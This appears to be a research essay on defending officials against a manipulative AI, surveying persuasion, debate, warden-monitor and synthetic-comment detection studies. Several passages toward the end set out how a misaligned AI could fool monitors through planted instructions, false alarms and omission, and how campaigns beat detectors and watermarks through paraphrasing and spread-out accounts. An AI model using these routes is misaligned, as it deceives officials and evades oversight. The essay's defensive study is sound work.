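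The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference. Listeners rated the slower AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less so on warmth or enjoyment. These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. But an AI that writes at a debater's pace seems to argue only about as well as a coached debater.

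This supports the symmetry claim. Any modern AI can write 300 words almost instantly, so an advantage that comes from volume is an advantage over people, and opponents can cancel it by using their own AI. The finding provides little evidence about how far one AI might be ahead of another.

It also makes access more important. Giving a watchdog a fast AI doesn't make an official read faster. If the watchdog gets twenty minutes and Agent-5 gets three hours, Agent-5 can make about nine times as many claims, even if both systems are equally good. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the further problem that equal access gives leverage to the companies that build the systems. Such a company, which in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, can decide which positions its model will argue for.

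### Adding the two sides together

Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader. Some people took part several times, but no one heard an opponent answer the AI's case. The results therefore don't directly measure how much an opponent with comparable AI could offset the AI's persuasion.

The simplest assumption is that opposing effects cancel point for point. If an AI moves someone 12.9 points one way and an elite debater without AI moves them 8.3 points back, the net effect would be 4.6 points, so the debater would remove almost two-thirds of the AI's effect. An equally persuasive opposing AI would reduce the net effect to zero, and one that is a tenth less persuasive would leave about 1.3 points. If the opponent doesn't get a hearing, the full 12.9 points would remain, which is ten times the effect left by having the slightly worse system.

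A few points can still matter, because an official who is close to undecided may need very little persuasion. Among listeners who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to one of the groups of humans.

Older research on political framing partly supports the idea that opposing messages cancel. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. For example, a planned rally by an extremist group can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, studied frames about such a rally and about a dispute over urban growth. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered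 it, and a weak argument gained little from repetition. This is consistent with the finding about volume, because the AI made many different claims instead of repeating one. But it suggests that an opponent with a single very good argument has a better chance than the claim counts imply.

One reason real effects might not add up so neatly is that two equal AIs may not have equally persuasive cases. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. The AI argued in favour with some and against with others. Both versions moved opinion their way, but the one in favour moved it further. If those effects added up, a listener who heard both would end up more in favour of feminism than before. Agent-5 might have the more persuasive case, because the argument that China is two months behind is simple and frightening, while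 its opponents would have to explain what a probe of a model's internal activity can show.

The order in which an official hears the two sides may also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an experiment with an AI as the judge, found signs that the judge favoured whichever side spoke second. The fading of persuasive effects is a stronger reason to expect people to favour the side they heard last. If an official heard the opponents ten months ago and Agent-5 this morning, and both were equally persuasive at the time, the follow-up figures would leave a net effect of 11 points in Agent-5's favour (12.9 minus 1.9), nearly as much as if the opponents had never spoken.

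Prior commitment could make this worse. By the time the opponents arrive, the official may have defended Agent-5 in public or built a career on its advice, so changing his mind would mean admitting a mistake. The participants in the British experiments had no comparable stake in their opinions. On the other hand, someone whom the first speaker has already moved a long way has more room to move back. In the experiments, the AI's margin over humans was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement. The researchers think room for change may be part of the reason.

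Reading the cases made by two AIs is also tiring. Six replies of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words, so an official would have to read about 3,500 words on one question to hear both. A busy official might skim the second case or not open it.

Finally, two AIs that flatly contradict each other might lead an official to distrust both. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. If the official ignores both AIs, he falls back on his earlier opinion or on the default, and the default favours an AI that is already running.

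### Opposed AIs before one judge

Other research does put two AIs in front of the same person. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed that people could supervise systems smarter than themselves by having two of them debate. Each AI tries to win, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

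Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helped 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of the scientific mainstream. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, using sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% afterwards. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

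The single adviser's average combines large shifts toward and away from the correct answer. People who were initially wrong switched to the right answer about 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but people who were initially right gave up their answer about half the time when the adviser was wrong. Debate helped mainly by making people less likely to abandon correct answers. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. A comparable opponent therefore helped considerably, although nearly a third of final judgements were still wrong.

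*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study with a stronger AI and harder material. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The 507 participants took part in five versions of the experiment. In the main debate version, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser again produced no improvement. Debate helped the honest side, but participants' final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

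Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not raise it further. A committee like the one overseeing Agent-4 might therefore do better to hear both sides and record its votes before members discuss the question.

Weaker AI judges were less reliable than people. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, the debate made it slightly more wrong. Under Vitalik Buterin's proposal to give officials a slightly weaker analyser, an official who lets the analyser decide who won the argument may therefore lose the benefit of listening himself.

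*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) tested when debate does help a weaker AI judge, using coding and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Without both conditions, debate had no effect, and the judge did less of its own checking once a critic had joined in. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

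If people resemble these judges, the opponents' AI has to find errors that the official would miss, and the official has to be able to check them. The AI doesn't have to be as eloquent as Agent-5 or argue indefinitely. But errors are easier to check in a piece of code than in a claim about an AI's secret goals.

It is harder to tell whether the honest side or the stronger side would win, because most of these experiments gave both sides the same model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, in a setting where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. That is encouraging if both sides improve together. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that giving one side a rhetorical edge moved the verdicts of 369 people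 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The truth seems to have a modest advantage when the AIs are equal, and an unequal contest could erase it. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, in which a stronger, dishonest AI argues against a weaker, honest one in front of people.

Without an opponent, true claims may be hardly more persuasive than false ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with one AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they never learned the answers, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. True claims did better than false ones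 only among people who were already very confident. In one of the experiments, people also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%), so opponents without an AI may start at a disadvantage.

### Larger models, extra training and accuracy

A developer with bigger models a few months before its rivals may not automatically have a lead in persuasion, because model size seems to matter less than one might expect. The largest study of this question, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring messages to the individual.

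A smaller experiment is consistent with this. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Some came from a small open model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Training this model on persuasive writing increased its texts' effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. Texts from GPT-4, a far larger model, persuaded readers no more than a neutral text did. This probably understates how persuasive GPT-4 can be in a conversation, because participants only read fixed texts. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

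The opponents could therefore make up for a weaker model by training it to persuade, at least within the range of models that researchers have tested. But OpenBrain could do the same with a stronger one. A watchdog or newspaper might also be less willing than a misaligned AI to train a system for persuasion above all else, because in the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

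Listeners don't seem to be put off by inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so inaccuracy isn't inevitable. But a persuader that ignores accuracy has more claims to choose from than an honest opponent, because it can use any claim that sounds good.

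The figures for the slowed-down AI allow a rough estimate of that handicap. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If honesty forced an opponent to drop one claim in five, it would lose about 0.8 points. This estimate treats a correlation as cause and effect, but it suggests that honesty is only a small handicap for an opponent with plenty of true things to say. An opponent with half as many usable claims would lose about 2.6 points. Agent-5's critics could easily be in that position, because the company and its AI hold most of the evidence.

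An opposing AI could also recover some of the loss by pointing out the falsehoods. Nobody did this for the listeners in the 2026 experiments, and the debate experiments suggest that it helps.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against expecting AI to transform the world suddenly. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

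AI clearly beat trained humans in the Oxford experiments, but the forecast was too narrow for this to refute it. The forecast did not cover whether debaters or canvassers would match AI at changing someone's opinion of a policy, which requires no sacrifice from the listener. The donation experiment is a closer test because listeners gave up real money. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to using donations as evidence in an earlier AI evaluation, where people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. The human persuaders in Oxford's experiments also worked alone, and the software kept them from pasting in prepared text.

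The forecast hasn't been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly. An ethical test would be hard to design, because it would have to ask people to do something that hurt them. The results are evidence against the broader view that humans are already nearly as persuasive as any AI could be. In text conversations with strangers, AI has been more persuasive than the best humans the researchers could recruit, though largely because it said more in the same time.

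The scenario in *AI 2027* works even if the forecast is right. The officials who follow Agent-5 believe they are serving their own interests, and for more than a year they are right by every measure they can see. Agent-5 has to persuade them that its advice is good. The experiments measured something much closer to that than to persuading people to harm their own interests.

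## Assistants and warnings that protect the listener

An opponent who wants to answer Agent-5 must first get time with the official. The protective assistant that Buterin wants officials to have avoids this problem because it is already present when the official starts talking to Agent-5. In 2026, several research groups built such assistants and tested them with people talking to manipulative AIs. Each group found at least one version that reduced the AI's influence, though under conditions that favoured the defence.

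### How a warden works

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called a warden, which is an ordinary language model with about a page of instructions. Each time the AI adviser sends the user a message, the warden reads the conversation so far, but not the adviser's private reasoning. It then either does nothing or sends the user a note that the adviser can't see.

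The instructions tell the warden to intervene if it finds any of these:

- manipulative tactics such as false urgency, guilt or a pretence of authority
- suspicious claims or inconsistencies that it can verify
- pressure that grows after the user has resisted
- attempts to get round normal procedures
- signs that the user is giving way inappropriately

They also tell it to hold back when a request looks routine, when the user is coping, when it has nothing new to add, or when its concern is speculative. A note gives a risk level (medium or high) and two or three sentences, including one concrete action. In a conversation about investments, for example, the warden pointed out that the adviser kept pushing one fund although the user's sound calculations favoured another, and told the user to stick to the calculations. The warden can't block or rewrite anything, and the user can act on the note,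 ignore it or question the adviser.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested this on 120 people, who each had four conversations with an AI. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a business strategy for a board meeting, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and in the other two it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the others had none.

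The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files and 38 for the business strategy. The reduction for the hiring decision was only 19 points and could be due to chance.

The warden also made honest advisers less effective, lowering the share of people who made the right choice after honest advice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it too often flagged normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged an honest recommendation of the fund with the best expected return as manipulation. The loss in the file task was less serious than it looks, because people usually offered narrower access instead of refusing to help.

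### How far apart the two models were

The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are fast, inexpensive Google models, one generation and roughly half a year apart. The experiment is therefore a fair test of Buterin's "slightly less" intelligent analyser, which passed, but it is a poor guide to a larger gap. OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind, but by late 2027 in the story AIs are doing the research, so a few months' lead gives a much larger advantage in capability.

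Wachowiak and colleagues explored larger gaps in simulations with seven families of models. In each family, the strongest model did the persuading, the weakest played the user, and the warden could be weak, medium or strong.

| Warden | Manipulative AI's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the user) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

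The weak warden, which was the same model as the simulated user, provided almost 90% of the protection that the strong one did. So a small model that often gave in when it was making the decision could still protect another copy of itself by watching from outside, perhaps because pressure is easier to spot when it is aimed at another model.

A second set of simulations paired models across families. The weakest model from each family acted as warden against the three most successful persuaders, which were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Some wardens were much weaker than the persuaders they faced, such as a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters against Claude Opus 4.6. Every warden still lowered the persuaders' success rate, and the Gemma model was one of the two that best combined protection with few false alarms.

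But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and honest advisers lost 14.8 points with the warden instead of 8.6. Even the strongest persuaders were models that anybody could use by May 2026, and nobody has tested a warden against a persuader that is better than every human at politics.

The tasks also suited the warden because they supplied much of the evidence. The investment task gave the payoff probabilities for each fund, so the warden could calculate the expected returns. Protection was weakest in hiring, where the answer depended more on judgement. Deciding whether to trust Agent-5 is closer to the hiring task than to the investment task.

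### Finding the manipulation

Other experiments suggest that detecting manipulation is the hard part. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, an interface tagged the manipulative replies, and they could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what motive it might serve. People without the tags moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with them.

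However, the tags came from the manipulative AI itself, which had to write down its next tactic before each reply, and the interface showed this to the user. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate AI classifier, its labels agreed with human ones barely more often than chance. Even two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows roughly what a listener could gain from a nearly perfect detector, but Agent-5 wouldn't reveal its tactics.

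This classifier failed where the wardens succeeded, but it had a harder job. It had to identify specific tactics and motives, whereas a warden only had to say something useful about a decision. The manipulator was also subtler, since it was instructed to use only one tactic per reply, drop any tactic after three uses, and back off when the user resisted.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used an independent detector, the open model Llama 3.3, to monitor a GPT-4o chatbot that helped people plan a trip and research a presentation. When the detector found manipulation, a cartoon dog barked. People who could dismiss these alerts followed 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who had no protection. In the clearest case, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. Half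 of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible alerts.

Each group had only 30 people, so the results are rough. Neither making users write a reply to each alert nor briefing them beforehand had a detectable benefit. Participants could also mark any message they found manipulative, but 80% never did. The dismissible alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation.

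### A paragraph of warning

A much simpler defence, which needs no detector, is to warn people before they talk to an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short notice shown before a political conversation with an AI. The notice explained that language models can make mistakes, that someone may have prompted them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The AI then argued against the person's initial opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

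Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That averaged only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI hadn't changed opinions much even without a warning. In the second experiment, the warning also told some people which side the AI had instructions to argue for. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, which is not a detectable difference. This is encouraging for anyone trying to warn officials about Agent-5, because outsiders don't know its goals and could give only a general warning.

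The experiments did not test whether the warning also made people less receptive to accurate information. Their overall trust in generative AI fell by less than one point, which could be chance, so the warning doesn't seem to have put them off AI in general, but this is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to accurate information. In the first experiment, the AI sometimes used facts and sometimes emotional appeals, and the researchers found no sign that the warning's effect depended on which it used. A warning that makes people resist factual arguments from a manipulative AI could also make them resist the same arguments from an honest one.

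The timing of a general warning would then matter a great deal, because the warning protects whatever the listener already believes. If an official reads it before meeting Agent-5, Agent-5 will have a harder time persuading him. But if he reads it months later, just before a watchdog's AI presents the case against Agent-5, it protects the opinions Agent-5 has given him.

| Source | Protection | What changed | Relative reduction |
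|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Private notes from a second AI | Decisions the manipulator wanted | 54% |
| Smith and colleagues | Tags based on the manipulator's own plan | Movement towards a harmful belief | 78% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts that users could dismiss | Slanted recommendations followed | 25% |
| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* | A paragraph beforehand | Change in political opinion | 48% |

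The tasks differ too much to rank the defences by these percentages. But a single paragraph had a sizeable effect, which makes it hard to argue that people are helpless against AI persuasion.

### Labels, counterspeech and corrections

Labels that identify a text as AI-written seem to do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, telling some that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which an explicit "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's steering either. A label only identifies the source, while the literacy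 warning also explains why the source matters. A label would also give officials no new information, since they already know that Agent-5 is an AI.

Opponents can also answer a message after it has appeared. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had an AI write replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They compared 36 versions of the system, most of which tailored the replies to the forum, the conversation or the commenter, and asked about 4,800 people to rate replies from seven of them. Raters found the replies somewhat more persuasive than generic ones when the model was shown the preceding messages, with or without some of the commenter's old posts. The four rated versions that relied on extra training did worse than the generic replies. In one of those four, 91% of replies never asked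 the commenter to behave differently and 9% were toxic themselves.

These ratings are guesses about whether a reply would persuade somebody else, and nobody measured whether it did. The study also used an old model, LLaMA 2. Still, it gives any group that plans to automate its rebuttals reason for caution, because the automatic quality scores tended to favour replies that people rated poorly. Cima and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment in which tailored replies could make users post more toxic messages, while generic warnings reduced hateful posts.

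Long conversations that correct a specific false belief have a better record. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This suggests an honest AI can undo some of the damage a dishonest one does. But it needs the person's time and evidence that somebody has already collected, and there is much less evidence about what Agent-5 intends than about the moon landings.

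### How the defence could fail

The participants in these experiments didn't have to find, install or pay for their assistants. An official could connect another company's software to Agent-5 only if OpenBrain allowed it or a government insisted on it. The assistant would also have to read everything, including classified conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend running such assistants on the user's own device for privacy, which usually means a smaller model. If the assistant slowed the official down, he would have a reason to turn it off.

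Users can also ignore an assistant that works. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the messages from people who could see the tags showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. People also tend to notice a warning less the more often they see it, and none of these experiments lasted longer than one session. In the group with dismissible alerts, Poonsiriwong and colleagues' detector raised about four alerts for every 18 messages scripted to contain no manipulation. At that rate, an official who received 200 messages a day from an honest adviser would get about 45 false alarms a day, and might stop reading the warnings before he needed one.

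A capable manipulator would take the warden into account. In the *LLM Wardens* experiments, the adversary's general instructions didn't mention a warden, so its success rate measures how often an AI succeeds when it doesn't know it is being monitored. An AI that knew could avoid urgency, flattery and guilt, and stop pushing whenever the user hesitated. It could also set off false alarms until the user lost confidence in the warden.

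The adviser could also persuade the warden. The warden has to read everything the adviser writes, so the adviser can include arguments or disguised instructions meant for the warden. Language models can be persuaded, since the ones simulating users gave in about a third of the time without protection. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test a direct attack on the warden. If one succeeded, the user would be worse off than with no warden, because he would take its silence as a sign that the advice was safe.

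Advice that misleads only by what it leaves out is probably the hardest problem, and Agent-5 mostly gives advice of this kind. Suppose an official asks for ways to keep America ahead of China, and Agent-5 describes four good options but leaves out a treaty. Every sentence is true and the official is under no pressure, so a warden that reads only the conversation has nothing to flag, and it is instructed not to speculate. The hotel experiment shows that people can resist a slanted comparison when they see both options and can look up the ratings, but they can't compare an option they are never shown.

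To catch omissions, the assistant would have to research the question itself and tell the official what was missing. It would then be more a rival adviser than a monitor, and would need to be nearly as good as Agent-5 at policy as well as at spotting manipulation. The short literacy warning may help a little, because it includes advice to expect one-sided information even when nothing looks wrong, but it can't identify which side is missing.

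### A whole public and a few hundred officials

Because of false alarms, wardens may do the public more harm than good. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative and a warden performs as it did in the experiment with people. In 1,000 conversations, it would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If all mistakes were equally harmful, a warden would be worth having only if at least about one conversation in five was manipulative. A short warning is cheaper and can reach everyone, but it might also weaken honest uses of AI, such as correcting conspiracy theories.

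The calculation is different for officials. At the same rate of one in 100, the warden is worth having if a manipulated decision does at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled good one. That is easy to believe when the decision is whether to let an AI design its own successor. Officials are also few enough that a government could give each of them a warden, train them to use it and have staff review the alerts. Computing costs are no obstacle, since the simulated conversations cost about four cents each, including the models for all the participants.

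Wardens would help most where the AI needs several people to agree. Suppose it needs consent from five people who decide independently, and it persuades each at the rate found in the experiment with people. It would get all five consents about 12% of the time without wardens and 0.3% of the time with them. If its opponents instead need all five to consent to stopping it, the AI would avoid being stopped more than 99% of the time without wardens and still about 84% of the time with them.

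Those figures also assume that the wardens fail independently. A government would probably buy one warden for everyone, and an AI that learned to get past it in one office could then get past it in all of them. Agent-5 could also study each official individually, since there are only a few hundred. In the *LLM Wardens* experiments, giving the manipulative AI a user's personality scores and answers to a few questions about their knowledge didn't make it detectably more successful, but Agent-5 would have months of daily conversations with each official to learn from.

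## Detecting synthetic campaigns

A protective assistant watches one conversation, but officials also use letters, online discussion and comments on proposed rules to judge what the public wants. An AI could write thousands of such messages under invented or stolen names. Opponents can see these messages, unlike Agent-5's private advice, but they have to show that the named senders didn't write them, preferably before officials act on them.

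Opponents can look for signs of AI in the text, check for the developer's watermark, ask for a record of where a message came from, or search for accounts that act together. With enough effort, a campaign can evade any one of these methods, but evading all of them at once is harder.

### Classifiers of AI text

A classifier is a program that learns from examples of human and AI writing and scores new text for how closely it resembles AI writing. The user sets a threshold, and the program flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also flags more text written by people.

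The best classifiers detect ordinary AI text well. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, Pangram, rarely mistook AI text for human text or human text for AI text, even on passages of under 50 words and on text that a "humanizer" program had rewritten to hide its origin. It was the only detector that could limit false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. People with enough practice can also detect AI text well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one.

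Text from newer models may be harder to detect, and a campaign can test its messages before sending them. If the campaign has access to a detector that catches 90% of AI texts, it can write about ten versions of each comment and send one that passes. Each comment then costs about ten times as much to produce, which is still very little.

There is also a mathematical limit. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

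AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. TV, the total variation distance between AI and human writing, is the largest difference, across all properties a text could have, between the probability that an AI text has the property and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

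The bound follows from this definition because being flagged by a detector is a property of a text. The share of AI texts that a detector flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Averaging this best case over all possible false-alarm rates gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human ones |
|---|---|---|
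| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem does not establish how similar AI and human writing are. The good detection results from 2025 imply that ordinary AI text was still easy to distinguish from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues were concerned about an adversary who uses an advanced model to imitate human writing more closely, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between the two.

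Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that an investigator often has more than one text. If the texts come from the same source, small differences add up, and the TV between sets of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. Suppose 60% of an AI's comments mention money problems, compared with 50% of human ones, and the comments are otherwise indistinguishable. For one comment, TV is 0.1 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. For 100 independent comments from one source, TV is about 0.69 and the limit rises to 0.95. For 500, the limit is above 0.999. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that length also matters, so a long letter is easier to classify than a two-line comment.

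In a public consultation, however, real and synthetic comments arrive mixed together, so nobody knows which ones share a source. In the same example, 20,000 human comments would contain about 10,000 mentions of money problems, give or take 140. If 20% of the comments were synthetic, there would be about 10,400 mentions, and the agency could be confident that something was wrong but couldn't tell which comments were fake. If only 1% were synthetic, there would be about 10,020 mentions, too small a difference to notice. Detecting even the 20% case requires knowing that the normal rate is 50%, and that rate probably varies by topic, since people writing about the price of heaters are likely to mention money more often than people writing about bird habitats.

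### Watermarks and records of origin

A watermark makes detection easier by deliberately making AI text different from human text. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list each time the model is about to choose a word. It then nudges the model towards green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green words and calculate

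z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is the number of green words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result, z, measures how far the green count is from what chance would produce. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word comment by a human should have about 100 green words. If a comment has 140, z is 5.7, and the chance of a human text scoring that high is roughly one in 100 million. This is why Sadasivan and colleagues note that their bound can be close to 1 for watermarked text.

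But if a second AI paraphrases the comment and the number of green words falls to 110, z is only 1.4, and about 8% of human texts would score at least that high. A campaign could also use a model without a watermark, such as an open model it runs itself. The method also works only if the developer applies the watermark and helps others check it. OpenBrain's staff rely on Agent-5, so opponents could hardly count on a watermark to expose Agent-5's own campaign.

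Records of origin let honest senders prove where something came from. The Content Credentials standard attaches to a photo or document a signed record of who made it and with what tools. This works poorly for letters and comments, because copying text into a web form leaves the record behind. As long as most genuine comments have no record, a missing one is weak evidence that a comment is synthetic.

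An agency can instead verify the sender, for example by requiring people to log in. This stops a campaign from inventing people, but not from using stolen accounts or paying real people to lend their names. It also makes commenting harder. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, who credits online comments with bringing in carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. She worries that people will stay away if they fear a data leak, and suggests asking for only a small detail, such as a ZIP code. This protects privacy but does little to stop a campaign that has bought a list of names and addresses, because the list already includes ZIP codes.

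### Accounts that act together

To detect coordination, investigators look for accounts that share an email or network address, appeared at the same time, post in bursts or repeat one another's arguments in the same order. Because these signs depend little on how a message reads, the search can work even when every message looks human. It also gives investigators the groups of texts that Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs.

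An AI can try to hide coordination by spreading its messages over weeks, giving each account its own history and using different networks. This takes more work than rewriting text, and one careless link between accounts can expose many of them at once. Honest campaigns also coordinate, which is a harder problem for investigators. When a charity asks its members to write to an agency, thousands of similar letters arrive within days, sent through the same software. Coordination is a reason to investigate, but investigators still have to find out whether the senders exist and agreed to the message.

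### What an agency can do with 20,000 comments

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and has a detector that catches 90% of synthetic ones and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The agency can trust a flag more when more of the comments are synthetic.

| | 20% synthetic | 1% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 4,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 3,600 | 180 |
| Human comments wrongly flagged | 160 | 198 |
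| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 52% |
| Synthetic comments missed | 400 | 20 |

The detector's flags are therefore fairly reliable during a large campaign but mostly wrong during a small one. The agency doesn't know in advance how large a campaign is, but it can estimate the synthetic share of comments as (f − 0.01)/0.89, where f is the share flagged. With 3,760 flags, f is 18.8% and the estimate is 20%. The estimate is less reliable when there are few flags. For example, if the true false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, an entirely human set of comments would look about 1% synthetic.

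In either case, the agency shouldn't simply delete the comments that the detector flags, because that would silence about 160 to 200 real people. But it can use the flags to decide whom to contact, and it can also contact a random sample of the unflagged senders to estimate how many synthetic comments the detector is missing.

In 2025, California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people, considered rules that would impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. In June, its board voted 7–5 against them. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

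The agency's staff were already suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages from supposedly different people came from the same CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and only five replied. Of those five, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them.

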